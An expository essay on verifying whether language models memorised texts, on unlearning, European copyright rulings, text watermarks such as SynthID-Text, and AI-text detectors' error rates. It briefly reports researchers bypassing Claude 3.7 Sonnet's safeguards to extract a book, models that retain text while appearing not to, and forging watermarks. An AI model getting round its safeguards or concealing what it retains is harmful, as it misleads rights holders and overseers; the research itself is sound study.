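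The δ in the inequality also allows training on a paragraph to raise the probability that the model produces it from, say, 10⁻²⁵ to about 10⁻¹⁰, which is far above the levels that counted as memorisation in the Llama census. Differential privacy can prove that nobody will extract the paragraph in a realistic number of attempts, but with values like VaultGemma's it doesn't prove that the model has encoded nothing about it.

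Sinha and colleagues also ran the usual extraction test, with 50-token prompts and endings, on about a million samples from the training data. They found no exact matches and no approximate ones, which they defined as differing by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they compared showed some memorisation. This result is more convincing than other failed extractions because the proof gives a reason to expect it, at least for text that appears only once.

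Protection against memorisation made VaultGemma much less capable. It performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 and 6% for the much older GPT-2. A method that stops a model from learning much from any one record presumably also makes it harder to learn facts that only a few records mention.

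### Checking the guarantee with planted strings

The proof assumes that programmers implemented the training procedure correctly. A mistake in the code that adds the noise could void the guarantee without any visible sign. Auditors can look for such mistakes with canaries, random strings like those Carlini and colleagues planted in training data.

Carlini and colleagues convert a canary's rank among the strings that they could have planted instead into a score called exposure:

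exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank).

A nine-digit canary that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, while one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. Using this measure, they found that two training recipes could produce models with almost the same accuracy but very different amounts of memorisation. With one recipe, they could extract a canary that appeared nine times in the training data. Stopping training early did not prevent memorisation, which began long before the models reached their best performance. Only differentially private training eliminated memorisation, with some loss of quality.

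To audit a claimed ε, testers can train models with and without a canary, then try to detect which ones had it. Say they detect the canary in a share t of the models trained with it, and wrongly detect it in a share f of the others. Ignoring sampling error, the inequality then implies that ε is at least ln((t − δ)/f). If t is 60% and f is 1%, ε must be at least 4.1, so a developer's claim that it is 2 must be wrong.

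A poor detection rate doesn't confirm the developer's claim, because a better attack might detect more. Canaries therefore give only a lower bound on leakage, and the upper bound has to come from the proof. If an audit finds leakage close to the upper bound, that bound can't be tightened much. A wide gap could mean that the upper bound is too loose or that the attack is too weak, and the audit doesn't show which.

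### Removing a text afterwards

People often object to the use of a text only after a developer has trained an ordinary model on it. The developer could train a new model without the text or its near-duplicates, which would be evidence that the new model had not memorised the text, but this could cost as much as training the first model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a text's influence from a trained model more cheaply, for example by training the model to give the text a lower probability.

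It is very hard to verify that a model has not memorised a text that was in its training data. The training record can't rule out memorisation, and the original training didn't limit the text's influence on the model. Even the people who build a model generally don't know what it has retained, and they can't look up where it stores a text. Lemley and Cooper contrast this with a file on a computer, where one can point to the ones and zeros that make it up. Applying differential privacy to later training doesn't help because, as Sinha and colleagues note, it leaves in place anything the model has already memorised.

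That leaves extraction tests, and a model that has learned not to recite a text will pass many of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recited *Harry Potter* only after Ahmed and colleagues had bypassed its safeguards, and the models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reproduced long passages of other books after further training on novels. These studies show that a model can keep a text while appearing not to have it, a possibility that anyone verifying an unlearning claim has to exclude. They don't show that any particular unlearning method failed, because the developers had not claimed to have unlearned the books.

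The natural standard for verified removal is a model trained from scratch without the text. The differential privacy inequality can express this standard if M(D) is the model after unlearning and M(D′) is the retrained model. If the inequality holds in both directions with small ε and δ, no test can reliably tell the two models apart.

Without a proof, a tester can compare the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give the text, which should be about the same. A much higher probability from the unlearned model means that it has kept some of the text, but a much lower one is also suspicious. If the retrained model gives a paragraph a probability of 10⁻²⁵ and the unlearned model gives it 10⁻⁶⁰, the unlearned model must still encode something about that paragraph to give it such a low probability. The tester should also give both models the same small amount of further training.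 If the unlearned model recovers the text sooner, the removal was incomplete.

The drawback of this comparison is that a developer who can train the retrained model could release it and wouldn't need to unlearn anything. Testers can instead try an unlearning method on small models, which take little compute to retrain, and then argue that it works in the same way on large ones, but this is another inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

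### The burden of proof in court

A tester can decline to make a claim, but a court has to decide for one side. When evidence is missing, the party with the burden of proof loses, and the judgment may read as though the other party had proved its case.

In November 2025, two European courts issued rulings within a week of each other that seemed to disagree about memorisation. In Munich, the music collecting society GEMA had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of the lyrics, according to Lemley and Cooper's summary. In London, Judge Joanna Smith of the High Court held in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) that the image-generating model Stable Diffusion "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

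The London judgment in Getty's case against Stability AI is poor evidence that Stable Diffusion has memorised none of Getty's pictures, because the court did not weigh successful extractions against failed ones. The law firm William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not contend that the model stored its pictures. Getty argued instead that the model was unlawful because making it had involved unlawful copies. By the end of the trial, the question was about an article that "never contains or stores those copies", according to the judge's own summary, reproduced in Wiggin (2025). Getty had also dropped its claim about the images that users could generate, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The judge did hear expert evidence on how such models work, which gives some support to her finding that the model does not store the pictures. Pinsent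 Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal to overturn the ruling in November 2026.

In a commentary on the case, Despoina Farmaki argues that memorisation is uncommon and that infringement claims are speculation unless someone shows that a model outputs the work. The second point fairly describes where the burden of proof lies. The first is less helpful in a dispute about one work, because memorisation varies so much from book to book.

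Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that GEMA won again in Munich in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, which has to pay damages. The case concerned six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that the model had copied the originals because people could get them out of it. The court compared this to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which also lose some detail. On this approach, one successful extraction is enough to prove copying, and it would be no defence that most attempts fail.

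When Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, American courts had not yet ruled on whether a model is itself a copy. If it is, making or downloading the model may infringe copyright even if nobody ever generates the text. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. Under such a rule, courts considering *The Da Vinci Code* would look at something like the 12.3% that a user could realistically extract, not the 68.5% that the model had memorised. The rule would also make the defendant's task easier, because a defendant can measure how much effort extraction takes with known methods but can rarely prove a complete absence of memorisation.

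*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI before the European Union's highest court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in chatbot answers. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the articles. His second reason, which the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), also gives, was that the publishers' right covers the "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use.

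Szpunar did presume that the chatbot had used the articles to answer questions, because Gemini can fetch web pages while preparing a reply. An answer that matches an article may therefore come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved, and it proves memorisation only if the tester can rule this out. Google, unlike the publisher Like Company, knows what it trained its models on. As long as Like Company has to prove that its articles were in the data, Google can win this point without showing anyone a record. If the burden were on Google, it would need a complete, checkable record to prove that the articles were absent.

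## Showing that a text came from a machine

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a novel can compare the model's output with the novel. There is usually no such source text for an essay of unknown origin, so the tester has to look for evidence in the essay's wording.

If the provider cooperates, that evidence can be a watermark, a statistical pattern that the provider adds to a model's word choices. Anyone with the secret key can test for it. Without a key, the tester can run a detector, a program that judges from the words alone whether a text is machine-written. Both tests produce probabilities rather than a witness like the publisher's prompt and output, and people easily misread probabilities.

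### Green words and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) made text watermarks widely known. Before the model picks each token, the software combines the secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens and draws the next token as usual. When several words would fit, the model often picks a green one, but when only one fits, it uses that word whatever its colour. Readers notice nothing, because the lists change at every step and a word that is green in one place can be red in another.

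Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Suppose the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary. In a text written without the key, about γ of the tokens will be green by luck. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top line is how many more green tokens the text has than expected, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, we expect 50 green tokens in unmarked text, give or take about 6. If there are 90, z is about 6.5. On a bell curve, the chance of a result at least this high in unmarked text is about 3 in 100 billion, but the curve is inaccurate this far from its centre. The exact chance of such a false alarm is about 7 in 10 billion.

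Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 9 out of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same 45%, but z is only about 2.1, and an unmarked text would score at least that high about 4% of the time. Repetition can also inflate the score. A song that repeats its chorus repeats the same green tokens, so the tester should count them only once.

The advantage of this test is that its false-positive rate depends on the random key, not on how people write. An unmarked essay in simple, predictable English is no more likely to match the key than an unusual one. Canaries have the same advantage in tests of memorisation.

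### Tournaments between words

At each step, a green list makes the model favour some words over others that would otherwise be equally likely. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this distortion on average. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) describe it in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* as a descendant of the green-list scheme that uses more of the preceding text and chooses words by "tournament sampling".

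Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and". The software draws four candidates from the model's own probabilities: "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". It uses the key and the last few words of the text to give each candidate word a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. If "overcast" and "windy" score 1 in the first round and "grey" scores 0, then "overcast" beats the first "grey" and "windy" beats the second. The two winners meet in the next round with new scores, and the software breaks ties at random. The published version has 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates, so the software calculates each word's chance of winning directly.

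These tournaments don't change the model's word frequencies on average. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of p. In a single match, both candidates are "overcast" with probability p², and exactly one is with probability 2p(1 − p). Over many contexts, "overcast" wins half of its matches against other words, so its overall chance of winning is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

When two different words compete, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, whereas a word in unmarked text has a score of 1 only half the time. A tester with the key averages the scores over the whole text and checks whether the average is too high to be chance. When both candidates are the same word, the winner has no such advantage. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica"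 can follow, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. For the same reason, code usually carries less of a mark than prose.

Google tested the method on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality in this mode, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper that introduced the method (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). Another mode gives up some quality for a stronger mark.

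Watermarks spread in 2026 because of European law. In June the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet the AI Act's marking rules, which took effect on 2 August. Providers must make generated text detectable unless it is very short, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to the rules by August, as Information Age reports. That month, Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. Anthropic's later help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, also lists many older models, some of which may not mark text reliably if a user changes the sampling settings. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives 2 December as the deadline for older models and reports that OpenAI was then focusing mainly on images and audio.

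Anthropic's key can't be used to detect text from another company's model, so someone testing an essay has to ask each provider separately. Anthropic's detection service was still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. A university might be able to test a student's essay while the student can't repeat the test.

### What a detected mark proves

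A detected watermark shows at most that a model was involved. Anthropic says that its mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Korean and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark just as an essay Claude wrote from scratch would. Light proofreading may involve too few of Claude's word choices for the mark to be detected, but in a long document even modest editing could add enough of them. Axios points out that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy up a press release could leave an AI signature in it. None of these results would be a false positive, because the model did choose the words that triggered the test, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that Claude wrote the text.

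Someone could also imitate a watermark to discredit a text or attribute it to a particular company. Jovanović and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a small model they had watermarked themselves. They counted an imitation as successful only if it was well written and passed a watermark test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. They succeeded more than 80% of the time against older green-list schemes, but only 4% of the time against SynthID-Text, or 15% when they collected more watermarked text to learn from. Their imitations also left statistical traces that a further test could usually detect, given enough text.

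We can't assume that the same percentages apply to Claude or Gemini. But the tiny probabilities from the z-score cover only accidental matches, so any realistic chance of imitation changes how we should read them. If one in a million of the texts a tester examines is a deliberate imitation, a score of 6.5 is over a thousand times as likely to come from imitation as from coincidence. Hardly anyone has a motive to forge a mark in ordinary homework, but somebody might have one for a leaked memo or a political speech.

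### Detectors in 2023 and now

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to be easier to predict, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, even though a machine had now edited them.

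However, Schnell also describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers.

Today's best detectors wrongly flag far fewer human texts than earlier ones did, and some of them are ordinary chat models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The models had no tools, web access or samples for comparison. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public datasets and included student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 English human texts. Pangram 4.1, a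 commercial program trained for the task, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts.

This ability is new. On a smaller sample of prose, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% accuracy and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. The hardest cases were people's texts that a model had rewritten or polished. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 81% of these, though some had only about 2% of their words changed and arguably should not count as machine prose.

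One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, and Pangram let them use its product for free. But other tests have produced similar results. In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tried three commercial detectors on 495 passages that well-known authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. An open detector had flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

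Old texts are convenient for such tests because no chatbot can have written them, but a detector might do well only by recognising that they are old. Desai and colleagues checked for this by changing every year in 190 documents to 2026. The leading models changed at most four of their verdicts on the prose, about as many as when given the same prompt again. The results on recent news are less clear. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human, about fifty times its rate on the main collection. Some of those flags may be correct, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

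Patrick Traynor and colleagues at the University of Florida call detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" in *Watching the detectors*. The false-positive rates above suggest otherwise for the best current products, at least on English prose of reasonable length. Machine-generated academic writing is still difficult to detect, however. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, the three detectors missed 10–18% of the passages overall but 24–29% of the scientific ones.

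Length affects detectors as well as watermarks. Chicago Booth reports that Jabarian and Imas found three commercial detectors less accurate on passages of under 50 words. Uchendu (2026) compared the two methods and found that detectors did better on short texts, while watermarks did better when someone had swapped individual words.

### Learners of English and other languages

The 2023 result still holds for some of the detectors that people can download today. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers from before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that relied on a simple measure of predictability. The researchers used each detector's standard settings, so the 100% rate may only reflect a badly chosen threshold. To isolate the effect of style, they also tested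 a version of each manuscript that a native speaker had edited. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the author and content stayed the same.

The collection that Desai and colleagues used includes 657 essays by learners of English. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of all the English texts, so at most one of these essays, and Pangram wrongly flagged none. Both rates are far below 61.3%, but 657 essays are too few to show that the rate for learners is as low as one in 10,000.

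There is less evidence for other languages. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-positive figures because some might have been machine-translated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measures sensitivity in other languages, where Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of machine-written texts and the open detector caught 36.3%. To judge a flag on a Turkish essay, for example, a tester would also need to know how often the detector flags human-written essays in Turkish.

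*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises a similar concern about autistic writers. It also points out that a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, cannot cite a source for others to look up. Chat models can explain their verdicts and quote the passages that influenced them, but their explanations aren't always sound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human-written because it contained a date from before the first chatbots. When it used this argument about human prose that a model had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

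### From a flag to a conclusion

A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this is 0.97 divided by 1/9,687, or about 9,400. The factor can't be calculated for Pangram because the test was too small to reveal any false positives. Carbon's figure is also uncertain because it depends on a single false positive. If Carbon's true false-positive rate were 1 in 2,000, the factor would be about 1,900, but a test of this size would still produce at most one false positive about 5% of the time.

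Because the false-positive rate is so small, it affects the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds much more than the sensitivity does. The detector in *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) catches only 55.5% of machine-written texts, many of them disguised, but its threshold allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so one of its flags multiplies the odds by 555. A flag from a detector that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% multiplies the odds by only 19.

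The probability that a flagged text is machine-written also depends on how common machine-written texts are among those checked. Schnell imagines using the 95% detector on 10,000 essays, of which 1% are machine-written. It flags 95 of the 100 machine-written essays, but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If half of the essays were machine-written, 95% of the flags would be right.

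| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Odds multiplied by | Correct flags if 1% of texts are machine-written | Correct flags if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 2023 detector on learners' essays, assuming perfect sensitivity | 100% | 61.3% | 1.6 | 2% | 62% |
| Schnell's example | 95% | 5% | 19 | 16% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, with its rate on recent news | 97% | 0.5% | 190 | 66% | 99.5% |
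| Cui and colleagues' detector | 55.5% | 0.1% | 555 | 85% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, with its rate on the main collection | 97% | 0.01% | 9,400 | 99% | 99.99% |

The false-positive rate has to apply to the writer in question. Cui and colleagues warn that a threshold can meet its target for a website as a whole while flagging a much larger share of human posts in one section, such as reviews or recipes. They therefore reject any detector whose false-positive rate might exceed 1% in any section, including a competing detector that catches 83% of machine-written texts.

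The false-positive rate also has to be the rate for the label that the detector gave. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays from before ChatGPT to check GPTZero and Pangram. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but the false-positive rate was much higher if "mixed" labels counted as well. With GPTZero, counting them and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. Applicants submit several essays, so the chance that an applicant gets at least one false flag is higher still. A result such as "98% AI-generated" is even harder to interpret. Schnell notes that the number might be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a score rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Even if it is a probability, it depends on how common machine-written texts were in the collection used to calibrate the detector.

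Running more detectors on the same essay adds less evidence than it seems to. In the 2023 study, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. The detectors were reacting to the same predictable style, and a teacher who submits an essay because it "sounds like ChatGPT" may have reacted to that style too. A watermark is better supporting evidence, because the chance of accidentally matching a random key doesn't depend on style. But if a student wrote the essay in Korean and had a model translate it, the detector and the watermark test could both come back positive.

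## Showing that a text did not come from a machine

On 6 October 2026 the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his short story "The Blue Fighter". Five days later, *The Atlantic* reported that the detector Pangram had labelled all of the story machine-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. CNN's *'An impossible argument to win'* (2026) is about what it is like to face such a charge.

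Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that the organisers interviewed Kundizeza, analysed the metadata of his drafts and let the award stand. A writer who has only the finished text is in a much weaker position. Kirichenko (2026) observes in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* that "proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing it".

A model that samples its words can produce any text, so the words can at most show that a person was much more likely to write them than a machine was. The more human and machine writing overlap, the weaker that evidence can be.

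### How far two sources overlap

Imagine an office where the staff and a chatbot both announce late arrivals, always using one of three messages:

| Message | Probability if a person writes | Probability if the chatbot writes | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "running late, sorry!!" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "I will be late." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Please accept my apologies for the delay." | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

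Suppose each source writes half of the messages. Someone who knows all these probabilities does best by guessing the source more likely to produce each message. The guess is wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the message, so each message adds half of its smaller probability to the error rate. The smaller probabilities add up to 0.5, so the error rate is 25%. No detector can do better, because the message contains no other evidence of its source.

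The sum of the smaller probabilities is the overlap between the two sources. Subtracting it from 1 gives the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far two probability distributions differ. If P_H(x) and P_A(x) are the probabilities that a human and an AI source produce the text x, then

TV = 1 − Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. If the two sources are equally likely before anyone reads the text, the smallest possible average error is

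(1 − TV) / 2.

Schnell derives this standard result to show that a better detector can approach the limit but never exceed it. When the distance between the two sources is 0, a detector can only guess at random. Perfect detection requires a distance of 1, which means that no text could come from both sources.

The error rate is an average over many texts, but an accused writer has to defend a single one. The wording of "Running late, sorry!!" favours a human author by 6 to 1, but "I will be late." favours neither a human nor a machine, so its author can't use the wording to show that they wrote it.

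Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a related limit on a common measure of detectors, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For any detector,

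area ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula holds because, for any set of texts a detector flags, the machine's chance of producing a text from that set exceeds the human's by at most TV. The sensitivity is therefore at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. The area under the line these two limits form is the right-hand side of the formula. In the office example, TV is 0.5, so the limit is 0.875. The best detector for those three messages gets 0.825.

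Sadasivan and colleagues warned that better models might imitate people more closely, which would make detection harder. They also pointed out that someone could train a model to imitate a particular person or group.

In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues replied that more evidence can make up for a small distance. As Schnell explains, they studied how many samples, or how long a text, a detector needs when the two sources differ only slightly. For n independent texts from the same source, a standard inequality limits the overlap to at most (1 − TV²)^(n/2). If the distance for a single text is 0.1, the best detector is wrong 45% of the time on one text, but at most 2.5% on 600 of them.

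That helps someone investigating an account that has posted hundreds of reviews, but not the author of one disputed story. A longer story can't make the best possible detector less accurate, but its sentences depend on each other, so the inequality doesn't apply to them. If a model imitated its target perfectly, the distance would be zero and more text wouldn't help.

The two results are compatible, and neither measures how large the overlap is in practice. A detector's test results give a rough minimum for the distance between human and machine texts, because sensitivity minus the false-positive rate can't exceed it. Gemini 4 Carbon had 97% sensitivity and a 0.01% false-positive rate on the texts that Desai and colleagues used, so the distance for those texts was about 0.97 or more. The best possible detector would misclassify at most 1.5% of them. When someone simply asks a model for an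 essay, the result is still easy to tell from human writing, even though models write far better than they did in 2023.

This figure holds only for the sources in the collection. Schnell stresses that human prose has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth revision write very differently, and that machine prose has none either. The gap could be much narrower between a scientist writing carefully in a second language and a model told to write like one.

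### What a clean result is worth

Even a very accurate detector supports a human author much less strongly than it supports an accusation. A flag from Gemini 4 Carbon multiplies the odds of machine authorship by about 9,400. If it doesn't flag a text, the odds of human authorship rise by a factor of

(1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − sensitivity) = 0.9999 / 0.03,

or about 33. If machines wrote half of the texts under test, about 3% of the unflagged ones would be machine-written.

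How strongly a clean result favours a human author depends almost entirely on how many machine texts the detector misses. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 5% would make the detector useless for accusing anyone of rare misconduct, but a clean result would still favour a human author by 32 to 1. If editing caused the detector to miss half of the machine texts, a clean result would favour a human author by only 2 to 1. A third of the unflagged texts would then be machine-written if machines wrote half of all the texts.

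A sensitivity of 50% is realistic for difficult material. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of machine-written web texts in languages other than English, so the absence of a flag raises the odds that such a web text is human-written by a factor of about 3.4. Cui and colleagues' detector caught 55.5% of a collection with many disguised texts, so a clean result from it raises the odds by a factor of about 2.2.

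A clean result would be as strong as Carbon's flag only if the detector missed no more than about one machine text in 9,400. It would be hard to show that any detector is this good. Testers can measure false positives on texts from before chatbots existed, a collection that will never change. To measure sensitivity, they need machine texts that represent every model and every way of using one, including models released after the test.

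A detector can also find no sign of machine writing for reasons unrelated to authorship. Kirichenko had models from four families write Russian texts for 45 tasks, wording each task in three ways, from a plain specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine writing. Kirichenko then used four methods to score how machine-like the texts were. Changing the wording of the tasks lowered the scores from three methods and raised the score from the fourth. In another test, changing only the formatting of a text switched a confident verdict of "machine" to "human".

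A clean detector result is weakest as evidence that a person wrote the text when the author could use the same detector beforehand. Someone who revised a machine's draft until the detector stopped flagging it will have the same result as someone who wrote every word.

### A missing watermark

Anthropic's help page states, "Lack of a detected mark doesn't mean the content wasn't AI-generated or processed." Anthropic explains that the text may have come from a Claude model that did not yet support marking, or from a platform that doesn't. A short passage may contain too few word choices for a reliable signal, and heavy editing, translation or mixing with other writing can remove the signal.

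These reasons explain only why Claude's text might lack a detectable mark. The author could also have used another company's model. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* also mentions services outside the European Union's reach and open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Suppose one company's models wrote 30% of all machine-written essays, and its test detects 95% of those. The test then catches 28.5% of machine-written essays, so a negative result is only about 1.4 times as likely for a human-written essay as for a machine-written one. If several companies' tests together covered 80% of machine-written essays with the same sensitivity, a negative result on all of them would be about 4 times as likely for a human-written essay.

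A missing watermark is better evidence that a text did not come from a particular model than that it did not come from any model. If a company knows that a particular model reliably watermarks long texts, a long essay without the watermark is probably not unedited output from that model. This could help a student accused of pasting in an answer from that model, if the company will run the test.

### When a person and a machine both contributed

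All these calculations assume that either a person or a machine wrote the text. When both contributed, "not machine-generated" has no single meaning. Schnell lists several things "machine-generated" could mean: that some of the machine's words remain, that most of the words are the machine's, that a machine wrote the first draft, that it supplied the main argument, or that the author couldn't have produced the work without it.

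Schnell's own article is a good test of these definitions. It began with a question Schnell asked GPT-5.6 Pro, which suggested early structures and titles and wrote parts of early drafts. Schnell chose which arguments to keep, corrected errors and rewrote most sections, sometimes with another model's help on the language. Schnell also made the final decisions about content and wording. Readers know this history because Schnell recorded it, and a detector couldn't reconstruct it even if it classified the prose correctly.

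Desai and colleagues asked separate questions about prose and ideas, which cover two of these definitions. For machine ideas in human prose, they used stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. For human ideas in machine prose, they used texts that a model wrote, rewrote or polished for a person. The table shows how often each model named the right source on a sample of 860 documents, which also included unmixed texts.

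| Model acting as detector | Human ideas, machine prose: prose | Human ideas, machine prose: ideas | Machine ideas, human prose: prose | Machine ideas, human prose: ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 96% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | 97% | 96% | 72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 79% | 98% | 100% | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77% | 98% | 100% | 30% |

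All five models were good at recognising human prose, even when the ideas came from a machine, but only Fable 5.2 reliably detected the machine's ideas. Its score of 98% could easily be a few points too high, because the sample seems to have contained only about 50 such stories (every score for them is a multiple of 2%). If any of the other four models classifies the prose as human, that is not evidence that the ideas are human too, and even classifying the ideas as human is only weak evidence that they are.

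The 77–81% for machine prose with human ideas is partly due to the researchers counting even very lightly edited texts as machine prose. Pangram applies its label only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on these texts. If an author had a model fix a few commas, the researchers would count the text as machine prose, while Pangram would probably classify it as human.

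Other mixtures of human and machine writing are even harder to classify. A 2025 study by Artemova and colleagues, reviewed by Kirichenko, found that editing by human experts made machine-written texts harder to detect, while texts edited by a model did not pass as human. In a large Russian collection published by Shamardina and colleagues in 2024, detectors identified freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine translations with only 62%. If a detector doesn't flag a text, that therefore gives little assurance that the text wasn't machine-translated. Whether a translation should count against its author depends on the rules that apply.

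A school usually wants to know whether a student followed its rules, which may be easier to settle than who wrote the text. A student can write an essay and still have used forbidden help, or use a permitted grammar checker and still be the author. If the rule is "no pasted text", a record of the writing session can show whether the student followed it.

### Evidence from outside the text

An early date, like that of the letter archived in 1950, is the best evidence of human authorship, but the date must apply to the exact words in question. Desai and colleagues removed some web texts from their human collection because someone had later added machine-written summaries to the originals, which dated from before 2022.

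A teacher can watch a student write a new piece of work. If the teacher can rule out hidden devices and memorised machine text, this is strong evidence that the student composed it. It is only indirect evidence about an essay the student handed in last week, because a student who writes equally well under supervision could have written the earlier essay but may still have had a machine do it.

A teacher discussing the essay with the student can, like Turing's interrogator, choose each question in light of earlier answers. The teacher can ask why the student chose an example, change an assumption and see whether the argument survives, or follow up a vague answer. Schnell shows that the best possible interrogation of this kind is at least as informative as any fixed list of questions. But a student can give good answers about an argument that a machine wrote, if the student understands it.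 An honest student may also do badly because of nerves or difficulty with spoken English.

Well-known authors might point to their style as evidence that they wrote a text. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%. Such evidence won't help most people under suspicion, because recognition depends on how much of an author's writing a model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of none of 91 stories by authors unknown to it. Recognising the author also doesn't prove that the prose is human, because an author can still be recognised after a model has reworded the text. The researchers found that rewording only partly hides who wrote a text, since clues in the content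 remain.

Most accused writers will have to rely on drafts and notes. Time-stamped drafts show that certain words existed at certain times, and a series of them can show a text developing, which counts against the suggestion that the author pasted in a finished text at the last minute. But drafts don't show where the words came from, since an author can copy a machine's text in stages or ask the machine for several drafts. Copies that a publisher or friend received before the accusation are more convincing than files the author produces afterwards. Missing drafts prove little, because many people overwrite their files or write on paper.

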